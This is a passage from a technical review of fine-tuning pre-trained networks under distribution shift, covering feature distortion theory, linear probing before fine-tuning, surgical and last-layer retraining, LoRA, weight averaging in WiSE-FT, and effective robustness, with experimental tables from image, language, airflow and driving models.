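For example, suppose each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂, the right answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂, and the pre-trained network has a single feature, x₁ + x₂. The feature is perfect, since a head weight of 2 gives the right answer for every input. The head weight starts at 0, and all the fine-tuning examples have x₂ = 0.

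Linear probing changes only the head, which rises to 2. The network then gives 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is right everywhere.

Full fine-tuning changes the head and the feature together. If the steps are very small, the square of the head and the square of the feature's weight on x₁ grow by equal amounts until the head times the weight equals 2. The head rises from 0 to about 1.25 and the weight from 1 to about 1.6. The feature's weight on x₂ stays at 1, because x₂ is zero in every example. The network now gives

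1.25 × (1.6x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 1.25x₂

Both methods fit the fine-tuning examples exactly. But for an input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the fully fine-tuned network outputs 1.25 instead of the correct 2. Stopping earlier would make this error larger, since the network's output for that input rises from 0 to 1.25 during training.

The example depends on the pre-trained feature being good. If the right answer were 2x₁ + 1.25x₂, the feature would be flawed. Linear probing would still give 2x₁ + 2x₂, while full fine-tuning would happen to give the right answer.

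### The theorem and its conditions

Kumar and colleagues prove a lower bound on the squared error L that full fine-tuning leaves on an unseen distribution:

√L ≥ √σ × [ (c/√k) × min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)² − ε ]

- ε is the distance between the pre-trained features and the ideal ones.
- φ describes how far the starting head v₀ is from the ideal head v*, with φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|.
- c is a number from 0 to 1 that compares the directions the pre-trained features respond to with the directions missing from the fine-tuning examples. It is the cosine of the largest angle between the two sets of directions.
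- σ measures how much the unseen inputs vary in the direction where they vary least.
- k is the number of features, and w* is the ideal network written as a single set of weights on the inputs.

The fine-tuning examples must leave more than k input directions uncovered, and c must be above zero. The shift must also be large, meaning that the unseen inputs vary in every direction, including those missing from the examples. Finally, the features must be good, because if ε is too large, the right-hand side is negative and the theorem gives no useful bound.

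The proof shows that the network gets some inputs wrong whether or not its head comes close to the ideal head. The features don't change in the uncovered directions, so the network can be accurate there only if its head is close to ideal. A head that starts out random has to change a great deal to come that close. But the head and the features change together, so the features in the covered directions also change a great deal, and the ideal head no longer works with them. This argument holds at every moment of training, so early stopping doesn't solve the problem.

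As the pre-trained features approach the ideal ones, linear probing's error on the unseen distribution becomes negligible compared with that of full fine-tuning. On the target distribution, full fine-tuning almost always has lower error than linear probing if the features are imperfect, because only full fine-tuning can correct them.

### Linear probing before fine-tuning

If a poor starting head causes the problem, one remedy is to train the head first. Kumar and colleagues recommend linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT). In the example above, linear probing brings the head to 2 and the error to zero, so full fine-tuning then leaves the feature unchanged.

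The proof that LP-FT avoids distortion covers only perfect features, for which linear probing alone would be enough. The evidence for LP-FT with imperfect features comes from experiments that fine-tuned image networks on six datasets and tested them on ten unseen ones. ImageNet was the training set for four of the ten tests, and CIFAR-10 for two.

| Method | Average accuracy on the target (6 datasets) | Average accuracy on unseen distributions (10 datasets) |
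|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Linear probing beat full fine-tuning on eight of the ten unseen datasets. The exceptions were re-creations of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which closely resemble the originals, so the shift was small. The theory also requires good features. With a weaker pre-trained network on animal photographs, full fine-tuning won on the unseen distribution too, by 71% to 66%.

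Without the DomainNet image dataset, linear probing's average lead over full fine-tuning falls from about 7 points to 5. After training on DomainNet's sketches, linear probing got 79.7% on other kinds of image, while full fine-tuning got 55.5%. DomainNet was also the only target on which full fine-tuning lost to linear probing, possibly because it has only about 20,000 training images.

The measured feature changes support the theory less strongly than the accuracies do. On the animal photographs, full fine-tuning moved the features of target images by an average of 0.0188 and those of unseen images by 0.0167. The features of unseen images moved less, as predicted, but only slightly less, whereas in the two-layer network the features in uncovered directions don't move at all. LP-FT reduced both movements to about 0.001.

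### An objection from CLIP

Nam, Heo and Lee (2024), in *Lipsum-FT*, repeated the measurement with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and got the opposite result. After they fine-tuned it on DomainNet photographs, the features of paintings, clip art and sketches had moved farther than those of the photographs. Nam, Heo and Lee suggest that real networks and datasets don't meet the theory's assumptions, since deep networks aren't linear and a painting is unlikely to be perpendicular to every photograph in the training set.

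Nam and colleagues also started from a different head than the one in the theorem. They used a head that CLIP builds from the names of the classes, rather than a random one. According to the theorem, a good starting head should reduce the damage, and Kumar and colleagues had suggested starting CLIP this way. Accuracy on sketches still fell from 56.9% to 50.6%, so a poor starting head can't be the only reason that fine-tuning harms performance on unseen distributions.

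Nam and colleagues propose that fine-tuning weakens the link between CLIP's image features and its text features. To measure this, they score images against thousands of random strings of text before and after fine-tuning, and average the squared change in the scores. Among the methods they compared, those that changed the scores less kept more of their accuracy on shifted images. Their method, Lipsum-FT, penalizes this change during training. The correlation doesn't establish that the weakened link causes the loss of accuracy, because a method that changes the network less overall would also change these scores less.

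### Why a larger head protects the features

Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, extend the theory to deep networks. They use the neural tangent kernel, which approximates a network's outputs as a linear function of small changes in its weights. Under this approximation, one pass of fine-tuning changes the features φ of an input x by

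Δφ(x) = η × Σᵢ Θ(x, xᵢ) Vᵀδᵢ

Here η is the learning rate, V is the starting head, and δᵢ is the error on example i, the difference between the right label and the predicted probabilities. Θ(x, xᵢ) measures how strongly a training step on example i affects the features of x.

Linear probing makes δᵢ smaller, which is essentially how Kumar and colleagues explained the success of LP-FT. Tomihari and Sato add that linear probing also makes the head's weights much larger. The feature change contains one factor of V, and its effect on the output contains a second because the changed features pass through the head. If V is ten times as large, the same output change therefore requires only a tenth of the feature change.

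The head grows because the usual training loss for classifiers keeps falling as predictions become more confident, and in linear probing only the head can change to make them so. In experiments with RoBERTa, a language model, linear probing increased the size of the head from 0.95 to 24.8 on one dataset and from 0.78 to 31.0 on another. Full fine-tuning left it almost unchanged. When the researchers rescaled the head before fine-tuning, larger heads almost always led to smaller feature changes.

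A large head also makes a model overconfident. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the largest gap between confidence and accuracy was 64 percentage points for LP-FT and 53 for full fine-tuning. Dividing the outputs by a constant chosen on held-out data reduced these gaps to 14 and 26 points without affecting accuracy.

The formula may also explain the CLIP result, although Tomihari and Sato don't discuss it. In a two-layer linear network, Θ is zero for an input perpendicular to all the examples, so that input's features stay fixed. But in a deep network, very different inputs pass through the same weights, and Θ need not be smaller for a painting than for another photograph. The approximation covers only a single pass of training and may not describe longer fine-tuning well, and the experiments used only language data.

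### Could distortion slow recovery on the target?

A handful of target examples spans only a few directions. In the linear model with fixed features, fine-tuning leaves the errors in the other directions unchanged. When the features and the head both change, fine-tuning can add new errors in directions where the pre-trained model was right.

A variant of the earlier example shows how. Suppose the right answer is 2x₁ + x₂, and all the source inputs had x₁ = 0. The pre-trained network has a head of 1 and the feature x₂, so it is right about x₂ and ignores x₁. Half the target inputs are (1, 0) and half are (0, 1), but the few fine-tuning examples all happen to be (1, 0). Full fine-tuning raises the head to about 1.6 and gives

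1.6 × (1.25x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁ + 1.6x₂

The average squared error on the target falls from 2 to 0.18, a recovered fraction of 91%. All the remaining error is on inputs that the model got right before fine-tuning. Updating only the first layer would keep the head at 1 and give the exact answer.

Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*. In their setting, half the target inputs come from the source distribution and half lie in new directions, and the same rule gives the right answers for both. With few target examples, there can be cases where tuning only the first layer almost certainly reaches zero error on the target, while the error of full fine-tuning stays above zero throughout training. In these cases, full fine-tuning changes the head too much, even though pre-training has already fitted it to the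 task.

The theorem shows that such cases exist, but not how common they are. Kumar and colleagues note that a very small set of examples may not span even the distribution it comes from. They cite earlier image experiments in which linear probing sometimes beat full fine-tuning on the target when examples were very scarce. Full fine-tuning did better on all 11 datasets once there were more than 30 examples per class.

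None of these studies measured feature distortion at successive points on a recovery curve, so it is only an inference that distortion contributes to slow recovery in real networks. The image experiments suggest that any such effect occurs only with very few examples.

### Updating the part that the shift affects

If changing every weight can damage features that still work, it may be better to change only the weights that need correcting. *Fine-Tuning without Distortion*, a workshop paper, makes this argument for training only the head, only the layer that first encodes the input, or only a few extra vectors placed before the input. In surgical fine-tuning, Lee and colleagues update one block of neighbouring layers and freeze the rest. They measured accuracy on new data from the target distribution, so their results show recovery there rather than performance on unseen distributions.

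| What changes in the target | Dataset | No fine-tuning | All weights | Best single block | Which block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, blur and similar damage | CIFAR-10-C | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First |
| Noise, blur and similar damage | ImageNet-C | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First |
| Subtypes within each class | Living-17 | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle |
| Subtypes within each class | Entity-30 | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle |
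| Labels, swapped in a fixed way | CIFAR-Flip | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Link between bird and background | Waterbirds | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| Link between hair colour and gender | CelebA | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

The best block to fine-tune depends on where in the network the shift first matters. Blur changes the pixels but not what counts as a truck, so the early layers can learn to correct it and pass on roughly the same features as before. Swapped labels leave the features valid and change only how they map to labels, which is the final step. For a two-layer network, Lee and colleagues prove that training the first layer can undo any invertible linear change to the inputs, and that training the last layer can undo any rescaling of the target outputs. They also construct cases in which training the other layer can't undo the change.

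Updating only some of the weights also worked better under natural shifts. On tissue slides from a new hospital, where lighting differs, updating only the layer that first encodes the image gave 95.6% accuracy, compared with 92.3% for updating all the weights. On satellite images from other regions and years, updating only the last three blocks gave 44.9%, compared with 38.9% for all the weights and 36.0% for the first layer.

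To test the explanation directly, the researchers damaged one part of a trained network by adding noise to its weights, then compared retraining a single part with retraining the whole network. When the first block was damaged, retraining only that block gave 92.5% accuracy, compared with 87.8% for retraining everything and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. Retraining only the damaged part had less of an advantage near the output. When the third block or the last layer was damaged, it was at most half a percentage point better than retraining everything.

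On the corrupted images, updating the first block helped even with one image per class, and its advantage over full fine-tuning shrank as target data increased. We would expect this if full fine-tuning overfits or distorts features mainly when examples are scarce.

Choosing the block is harder in practice. The best-block figures come from training every option and choosing the best on held-out target data, which someone with ten labelled examples doesn't have. Lee and colleagues also tested a rule that needs only one training run and gives larger learning rates to layers whose gradients are large relative to their weights. The rule matched or beat full fine-tuning on all seven datasets in the table, but on the swapped labels it reached only 87.7%, compared with 93.8% from retraining the last layer.

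### When the last layer is enough

Retraining the last layer works well when the network has already learned the right features but gives them the wrong weights. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) studied this in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, using Waterbirds, a set of pictures of land birds and water birds. In 95% of the training pictures, the background (land or water) matches the bird, so a network can classify most of them correctly using the background. Its accuracy drops on pictures where the bird and background don't match.

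The network still learns about the birds. One version, trained on pictures in which bird and background always matched, had an accuracy of 38.4% on the worst group of ordinary test pictures. Replacing the backgrounds with plain grey raised its worst-group accuracy to 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained on birds without backgrounds.

They therefore kept the feature extractor and trained a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers from each group. Worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA, where the network had relied on gender to predict hair colour. On test data with the original mix of groups, average accuracy fell by about 4 points on each dataset, because background in Waterbirds and gender in CelebA do help predict the label in that mix.

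The same method improved accuracy only slightly on ImageNet-R, a collection of art, cartoons and other renditions of everyday objects. The new last layer was trained on 45,000 pictures with mixed-up backgrounds, but backgrounds weren't the main difference in ImageNet-R. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, also applied the method to medical data. They conclude that it can improve worst-group accuracy but that the retrained model remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

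A useful feature can also be easier to read from an earlier layer than from the last one. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD Generalization*, froze trained networks, attached a linear classifier to each layer, and chose the best layer on held-out target data. With at most 3% of the available target examples, the best earlier layer beat last-layer retraining by 5.7 points on Waterbirds, 3.4 on CelebA, and 27 on a harder version of CelebA with several misleading clues.

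When all the target examples were used, the advantage on the harder CelebA task shrank to 6.3 points. The advantage also depended on the architecture. On images with added noise and blur, it was 6.3 points for a convolutional network and 1.3 for a transformer.

The researchers suggest that earlier layers respond less to the shift. In the last layer before the classifier, test examples from rare groups lay unusually far from training examples of the same group, but they were closer in earlier layers. Even classifiers trained only on source data did better on earlier layers, with worst-group accuracy on CelebA rising from 56% to 82%. Choosing the layer still required labelled target examples. The study compares frozen layers only with one another, so it doesn't show whether training a classifier on an earlier layer would beat full fine-tuning.

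### What frozen weights recover in the airflow study

Pochinapeddi and colleagues used partial fine-tuning to find out what pre-training had contributed to their airflow network. They trained different parts of it on 1,000 simulations of the new wings. In one version, they updated only the final layer and the normalization settings, which rescale the values inside the network. In another, they froze all the pre-trained weights and added an adapter, a set of small trainable layers that run alongside the original ones.

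| What they trained | Lift error, new shapes | Lift error, new shapes and transition model |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.495 | 0.330 |
| Normalization and final layer (0.05% of weights) | 0.0566 | 0.0602 |
| Adapter (5% extra weights) | 0.0412 | 0.0487 |
| Second half of the network (35% of weights) | 0.0399 | 0.0493 |
| All weights | 0.0387 | 0.0478 |
| All weights, from scratch | 0.0537 | 0.0605 |
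| Adapter on random frozen weights | 0.1117 | 0.1150 |
| Normalization and final layer on random frozen weights | 0.5526 | 0.3497 |

Updating only the normalization layers and the final layer gave about the same error as training from scratch, or slightly higher. The pre-trained weights therefore did not reduce error unless fine-tuning could do more than rescale the network's features and recombine them in the final layer.

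On the new shapes, however, updating those 0.05% of the weights closed 96% of the gap between the zero-shot error and the error after full fine-tuning (the recovered fraction). Most of the zero-shot error was therefore simple to correct, and pre-training's advantage over training from scratch was in the difficult remainder. Even the simple correction relied on pre-trained features, because the same method applied to random frozen weights left the error higher than the pre-trained network's zero-shot error.

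The adapter recovered 83% of the advantage that full fine-tuning had over training from scratch on the new shapes:

(0.0537 − 0.0412) / (0.0537 − 0.0387) = 0.83

The same adapter did about twice as badly as training from scratch when the frozen weights were random, so its success came from the pre-trained features and not just from the extra weights.

The 83% is a rough figure from one random choice of training examples, and the same calculation gives 93% with the transition model added. When the 1,000 simulations covered more wings with fewer flight conditions each, the figures were 81% for the new shapes and 60% with the transition model. The adapter captured more than half the benefit each time, but it isn't clear from these four numbers whether it does worse under a larger shift.

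Full fine-tuning had the lowest error in every comparison. If it distorted useful features, the harm to accuracy on the target was smaller than the benefit of adjusting them. The experiment doesn't test the theorem's main condition, because the airflow network predicts the same quantities before and after the shift, so it doesn't need a new, randomly initialized head. With 10 or 50 simulations instead of 1,000, freezing more of the network might have worked better.

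### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a popular way to fine-tune large models with fewer trainable parameters. It freezes a weight matrix and learns a correction to it that is the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a rank-8 correction has about 12,000 trainable parameters, compared with about 590,000 in the full matrix.

Tomihari and Sato's analysis suggests that any protection LoRA gives the pre-trained features depends on its settings and doesn't follow automatically from restricting the correction in this way. In a two-layer linear network, the part of a training step that comes from changing the features is approximately the same for LoRA as for full fine-tuning, multiplied by a constant that depends on the rank and the size of the starting values. LoRA would then behave much like full fine-tuning with suitable settings, but it changes the features less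 with typical ones. On one of their language datasets, changes to the features accounted for about 20% of the initial change in the output under full fine-tuning and 0.04% under LoRA.

*Matched-Learning-Rate Analysis of Attention Drift and Transfer Retention in Fine-Tuned CLIP* (Xia, 2026) compares LoRA with full fine-tuning. Earlier studies often used different learning rates for the two methods, so Xia trained both at the same four rates, on either satellite images or photographs of pets. Xia then tested each model on CIFAR-100, a set of everyday images absent from the fine-tuning data. CLIP's accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 60% before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on satellite images, it averaged 45% with LoRA and 11% with full fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on pets, it averaged 58% with LoRA and 9% with full fine-tuning.

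LoRA and full fine-tuning can change the network by different amounts at the same learning rate, so part of LoRA's advantage may come from having learned less. At the lowest rate, LoRA reached only 19% accuracy on the pets, and it kept nearly all its accuracy on CIFAR-100 because it had hardly adapted. It is fairer to compare the methods at their best learning rates for the target, where LoRA reached 91.9% on the pets and 52% on CIFAR-100, and full fine-tuning reached 91.2% and 5%. On this task at least, LoRA learned the target just as well and lost far less accuracy on CIFAR-100.

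## Gains on the target, losses on other distributions

Fine-tuning that makes a model more accurate on its target distribution can make it less accurate on others. The gains on the target are often very large for specialised images. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested three vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, and then fine-tuned each with low-rank adapters. The table gives accuracy before and after fine-tuning.

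| Model | Wildlife cameras | Tissue slides | Satellite images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 4.6% → 91.1% | 51.1% → 95.3% | 16.3% → 72.7% |
| Phi-3.5-vision | 9.9% → 91.2% | 66.7% → 93.4% | 10.9% → 77.0% |
| InstructBLIP | 1.9% → 12.1% | 68.0% → 99.9% | 18.2% → 41.2% |

The tissue task has only two answers, so LLaVA's 51% was no better than guessing. InstructBLIP was the exception on wildlife, where it stayed at 12%. Its adapters had rank 8, compared with 128 for LLaVA and 64 for Phi. That rank may have been too small for a task with over a hundred species but large enough for a yes-or-no question.

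We probably can't infer much from these results about recovery from a few examples, since the standard wildlife training set has about 130,000 images. Jeon and colleagues also don't state whether the wildlife test photographs came from the cameras used in fine-tuning or from new ones, so the 91% could apply to either the target distribution or an unseen one.

### What CLIP loses

CLIP can classify a photograph without fine-tuning by comparing it with captions such as "a photo of a lemon". In *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet and tested it on five other image collections with the same kinds of object.

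| Test images | Zero-shot | Fine-tuned on ImageNet | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (target) | 68.3% | 81.3% | +13.0 |
| Re-creation of ImageNet | 61.9% | 70.9% | +9.0 |
| Sketches | 48.2% | 46.3% | −1.9 |
| Objects in unusual settings | 53.0% | 49.6% | −3.4 |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions | 77.6% | 65.6% | −12.0 |
| Photographs that an older network got wrong | 49.8% | 36.7% | −13.1 |
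| Average of the five unseen collections | 58.1% | 53.8% | −4.3 |

The average falls despite a large gain on the re-creation of ImageNet, which closely resembles the target. All the losses are on the other four distributions. *Robust Fine-tuning of Zero-shot Models via Variance Reduction* (Zhu, Cui and Zhang, 2024) reports almost the same result for the same version of CLIP, with the average falling from 58.4% to 53.7%.

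Fine-tuning doesn't always lower accuracy on unseen distributions. When Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP on wildlife photographs, its score rose from 15 to 52 on the cameras used in fine-tuning and from 16 to 40 on new cameras. (The score runs from 0 to 100 and counts every species equally.) CLIP had performed poorly on both sets before, so there was little performance to lose. But fine-tuning opened a 12-point gap between familiar and new cameras, where there had been almost none.

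Accuracy on the target distribution is a poor guide to how much accuracy a model has lost on others. In one comparison, changing the learning rate by a factor of ten changed ImageNet accuracy by at most 0.3 points but changed accuracy on the shifted images by as much as 8 points. A developer who chooses the settings with the best accuracy on held-out target data could easily choose ones that do more harm on other distributions without noticing.

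### Effective robustness

A more accurate model usually does better on unseen distributions too, as the "accuracy on the line" results showed. To find out whether a model is unusually robust, researchers compare it with others of the same target accuracy. They fit a curve β that predicts unseen accuracy from target accuracy, using models trained without the method or extra data under study. The effective robustness of a model f is its distance above that curve:

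ρ(f) = unseen accuracy of f − β(target accuracy of f)

For example, suppose ordinary models with 70% accuracy on the target get 50% on an unseen distribution, and those with 80% get 62%. Partway through fine-tuning, a model has 70% on the target and 60% on the unseen distribution, so its effective robustness is 10 points. At the end it has 80% and 63%, so its effective robustness is 1 point. Its accuracy on the unseen distribution has risen by 3 points, but it has lost almost all of its advantage over ordinary models.

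Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2022) found a similar pattern in *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, when they tested image networks after every pass through the fine-tuning data. The effective robustness of pre-trained networks rose, peaked in the middle of fine-tuning, and then declined. Networks that started from random weights never had significant effective robustness. Larger networks and larger, more varied pre-training datasets gave higher peaks.

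Some of the advantage survived on certain unseen distributions but not on others. One large network fine-tuned on ImageNet lost all of its advantage on the re-creation of ImageNet but kept some on artistic renditions and on objects in unusual settings. At its peak, the most accurate of these networks correctly classified about 10% of the images that every ordinary model in the comparison got wrong, so different images seem to have been difficult for it.

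Preventing a network from forgetting its pre-training data doesn't guarantee that it keeps its robustness advantage on other distributions. Andreassen and colleagues tested this with a small network pre-trained on ImageNet. Fine-tuning it to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10 cut its ImageNet accuracy from 69% to 39%. Mixing ImageNet pictures into the fine-tuning data kept that accuracy at 63%, but effective robustness was no higher.

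A model with low accuracy can also have high effective robustness. On wildlife images, Singh and colleagues measured an effective robustness of 8.5 points for zero-shot CLIP, although its unseen accuracy was 23 points below that of their reference model. Its target accuracy was so low that the curve predicted an even lower unseen accuracy than CLIP achieved. The researchers therefore count a method as an improvement only if it raises both effective robustness and unseen accuracy, and they call the change in unseen accuracy relative robustness.

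### Averaging the old and new weights

If the original model is better on unseen images and the fine-tuned one is better on the target, a mixture might do well on both. Wortsman and colleagues call their method WiSE-FT, for weight-space ensembles for fine-tuning:

1. Keep a copy of the zero-shot weights, θ₀. For CLIP these include a final layer built from the text of the class names.
2. Fine-tune in the usual way to get new weights, θ₁.
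3. Choose a mixing weight α between 0 and 1, and replace every weight in the network with (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁.

The result is a single network that takes no more compute to run than the original. Trying another value of α requires testing but no further training. The table gives the results for the same version of CLIP as before.

| Mixing weight α | ImageNet | Average of five unseen collections |
|---|---|---|
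| 0 (zero-shot) | 68.3% | 58.1% |
| 0.2 | 76.4% | 62.5% |
| 0.4 | 80.5% | 63.5% |
| 0.5 | 81.7% | 63.0% |
| 0.6 | 82.4% | 61.9% |
| 0.7 | 82.6% | 60.6% |
| 1 (fine-tuned) | 81.3% | 53.8% |

At α = 0.4, the mixture has nearly all the fine-tuned model's accuracy on ImageNet and beats both the fine-tuned and zero-shot models on the unseen collections. Using the fine-tuned model for a random 40% of images and the zero-shot model for the rest would give only 73.5% on ImageNet and 56.4% on the unseen collections. At α = 0.5, the mixture beats the fine-tuned model even on ImageNet. Wortsman and colleagues recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the unseen distribution.

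Averaging also helped when the zero-shot model was poor. On photographs from new wildlife cameras, the zero-shot model scored 16, the fine-tuned model scored 40 and an equal mixture of the two scored 46.

### Why averaging might work

The benefit of averaging the zero-shot and fine-tuned models' weights is easiest to explain when fine-tuning has changed only the final linear layer. The outputs are then a linear function of the weights that differ, so averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two models' outputs. That helps if the models make different mistakes and each has a larger gap between its top two scores where it is more reliable. Wortsman and colleagues found that the models did make different mistakes, and that the gap was usually larger for the zero-shot model on shifted images and for the fine-tuned model on ImageNet. The average therefore tended to follow the better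 model without any information about where an image came from.

This argument doesn't carry over directly to full fine-tuning, because a deep network's output is not a linear function of all its weights. Averaging the weights of two networks trained separately from random starting points typically gives a network that does no better than guessing. CLIP is a different case because its fine-tuned weights were trained starting from its original ones. Earlier work had found that error can stay low along the straight line between the weights of two networks fine-tuned from the same starting point. The same seems to hold between CLIP's original and fine-tuned weights, but why it does is still an open problem.

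Averaging may also undo some of the harm from fitting noisy labels, as moving only part of the way to the new weights did in the linear model. This might explain why the averaged model can beat the fine-tuned model on the target itself, though nobody has shown that label noise is the cause in CLIP.

### Averaging with few labels

Singh and colleagues tested averaging and several other methods with much less fine-tuning data, using 1, 5 or about 13 images per class for ImageNet. A new final classification layer trained on CLIP's frozen features averaged 50.8% on ImageNet and 27.5% on the unseen collections, far below the 67.9% and 57.4% that zero-shot CLIP reached without any labels. WiSE-FT, which starts from CLIP's text-based final layer, improved robustness at every amount of data.

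On wildlife images, WiSE-FT with CLIP was the only method that improved robustness at every amount of data. It failed with MSN, a network pre-trained on ImageNet pictures without labels. MSN has no zero-shot classifier, so Singh and colleagues averaged a linear-probed version with one they had linear-probed and then fully fine-tuned. With all the wildlife data, the averaged model's unseen accuracy was about 6 points below the reference model's. Averaging seems to work only if the starting model can already do the task in some way, or at least makes errors that differ usefully from the fine-tuned model's.

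The tissue slides are weaker evidence for averaging than they first appear. WiSE-FT with CLIP again improved robustness at every amount of data, but with α = 1, which in the usual notation means the fine-tuned model with none of the original weights mixed in. Zero-shot CLIP had close to chance accuracy on these slides, so there was little reason to mix in its weights. Effective robustness is also a poor measure here, because the fitted curve explained only 50% of the variation in unseen accuracy, compared with 94% for ImageNet.

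Researchers disagree about whether CLIP is the right starting point for such images. In *Robust Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Domain Generalization*, Vogt-Lowell, Lee and colleagues (2023) report that CLIP fine-tuned on few examples beat vision-only models on difficult natural shifts, on both the target and unseen distributions. Singh and colleagues found that DINO, a vision-only network, beat CLIP on slides from an unseen hospital, by 84.3% to 77.3%. They kept both networks frozen and trained only a classifier, so the results may differ because of how the models were trained more than which pre-trained models were used.

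### Choosing the mixture image by image

A single mixing weight is a compromise, since the best α for ImageNet is higher than the best α for the unseen collections. Zhu and colleagues instead choose a different weight for each image. They collect the training images that the zero-shot model got wrong and the fine-tuned model got right. Their method gives more weight to the fine-tuned model's output when a new image's features are close to this set, and more to the zero-shot model's output when they are far from it.

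With the same version of CLIP, this gave 82.3% on ImageNet and 61.8% on the unseen collections. They report a 1.6-point improvement on the unseen collections over averaging the two models' outputs with a fixed weight. In their tests, averaging the models' weights gave 82.5% and 60.6%, so compared with that, the new method was 1.2 points better on the unseen collections and 0.2 points worse on ImageNet.

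Even that may come from the choice of α. Their weight-averaging result is close to the α = 0.7 row in the table above, while the α = 0.6 row has 82.4% and 61.9%, practically the same as the newer method's results. The two papers used separately fine-tuned CLIP models, so this isn't an exact comparison, but the models had almost identical accuracies. The newer method also has to run both networks on every image. Its advantage may be that it needs only target data to choose its settings, whereas finding the best α for an unseen distribution requires examples from it.

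### Poor extrapolation and biased data

In their 2024 paper *Ask Your Distribution Shift if Pre-Training is Right for You*, Cohen-Wang, Vendrow and Madry conclude that, as a rule of thumb, pre-training helps with poor extrapolation but not with bias in the fine-tuning data. A model extrapolates poorly when it does badly on inputs unlike any in its fine-tuning data, such as sketches after training on photographs. Biased data can teach the model a misleading clue, such as the background in the pictures of land birds and water birds described earlier.

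Their theory explains this for logistic regression, a linear model for classification. As in linear regression, fine-tuning keeps the starting weights only along directions that its examples don't span, so pre-training can help on inputs that point in those directions. But every bird picture has a background, so fine-tuning sets the background's weight. If the background predicts the label in the fine-tuning data, the model will use it whatever the starting weights were.

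Pre-training and methods that correct bias address different failures, so it is worth combining them. The choice of fine-tuning data can also matter more than the amount. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that a very small set without the bias, even one with little variety, could give a much more robust model than a large biased set. The small set only has to avoid teaching the bias, because the pre-trained model supplies the variety.

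The rule compares a fine-tuned model with one trained from scratch, so it doesn't imply that fine-tuning preserves everything the pre-trained model could do. CLIP's losses on paintings and sketches are therefore consistent with the rule.

### A driving model that became more sensitive

In *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) tracked several measures while adapting driving models, including TransFuser, a network that plans a car's path from cameras and a laser scanner. They fine-tuned a simulator-trained version of TransFuser on 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 frames from real cities, and used a second version, trained on real driving, as the reference.

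Before fine-tuning, the simulator-trained network's plans changed far more from one frame to the next than the reference network's. Fine-tuning on 20,000 frames closed 75% of that gap. The average distance between the network's plans and the human driver's path also fell from 8.0 metres to 1.4.

Fine-tuning made the model's plans more sensitive to damaged images. After fine-tuning on 1,000 frames, darkening an image changed the plan 2.4 times as much as before, and compressing the image changed it 3.4 times as much. This happened in every city. Linear probing before full fine-tuning, the usual remedy for feature distortion, did not prevent it. The distance between the plan and the driver's path fell steadily, so that measure alone would not have revealed the problem.

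A second model, ReCogDrive, had no such increase. Huang and colleagues froze the part that processes images and updated only the language model and output layers. The model's responses to damaged images fell to between a third and a little over half of their original size. Its response to replacing the whole image with plain grey also fell, so part of this drop came from the model relying less on the image, not from greater robustness.

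Fine-tuning also can't supply information the camera doesn't capture. The researchers cropped ReCogDrive's images and fine-tuned it on the cropped version, this time also updating its image-processing part. When the crop kept 60% of each dimension, fine-tuning removed 88% to 90% of the error the crop had added. When it kept 30%, fine-tuning removed 76%. Here the recovered fraction is lower under the larger shift, partly because more of the road is missing from the picture.

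In a test on a real car, a camera-based model called LTF completed all five trips on a 143-metre route before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on 2,667 local samples lowered its error on held-out local recordings and triggered none of the offline warning measures. But in two trips after fine-tuning, the model drifted out of its lane both times. Two trips are very few, though the contrast with the earlier five is hard to dismiss. Small errors can build up on the road, as they do in long physics rollouts, because each steering decision changes what the camera records next.

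### Forgetting the source

Forgetting is a loss of performance on the source distribution after fine-tuning on the target. Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *Theory on Attention Dynamics for Out-of-Distribution In-Context Learning* that forgetting often grows with the shift. They trained BERT, a small language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences from fiction. They then fine-tuned it on groups of 10,000 examples from four other genres, sorted by how closely the examples resembled the fiction. For government documents, telephone conversations and magazine articles, forgetting increased steadily as the examples became less similar. For travel writing, it stayed about the same.

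Their theory covers a much simpler network with a single attention layer, the component that decides which parts of the input to use. Each source feature k has a shifted counterpart in the target, and γₖ measures how well the two line up, from 1 (the same direction) to −1 (opposite directions). Fine-tuning has two effects on the source:

- The score for the correct feature rises by γₖ²Δ, where Δ is the increase that fine-tuning produced on the target. This is never negative, so it can only help.
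- The score for a wrong feature n changes by −γₖγₙΛ, where Λ is the corresponding decrease on the target. If γₖ and γₙ have the same sign and Λ is positive, interference from the wrong feature falls. If they have opposite signs, it grows.

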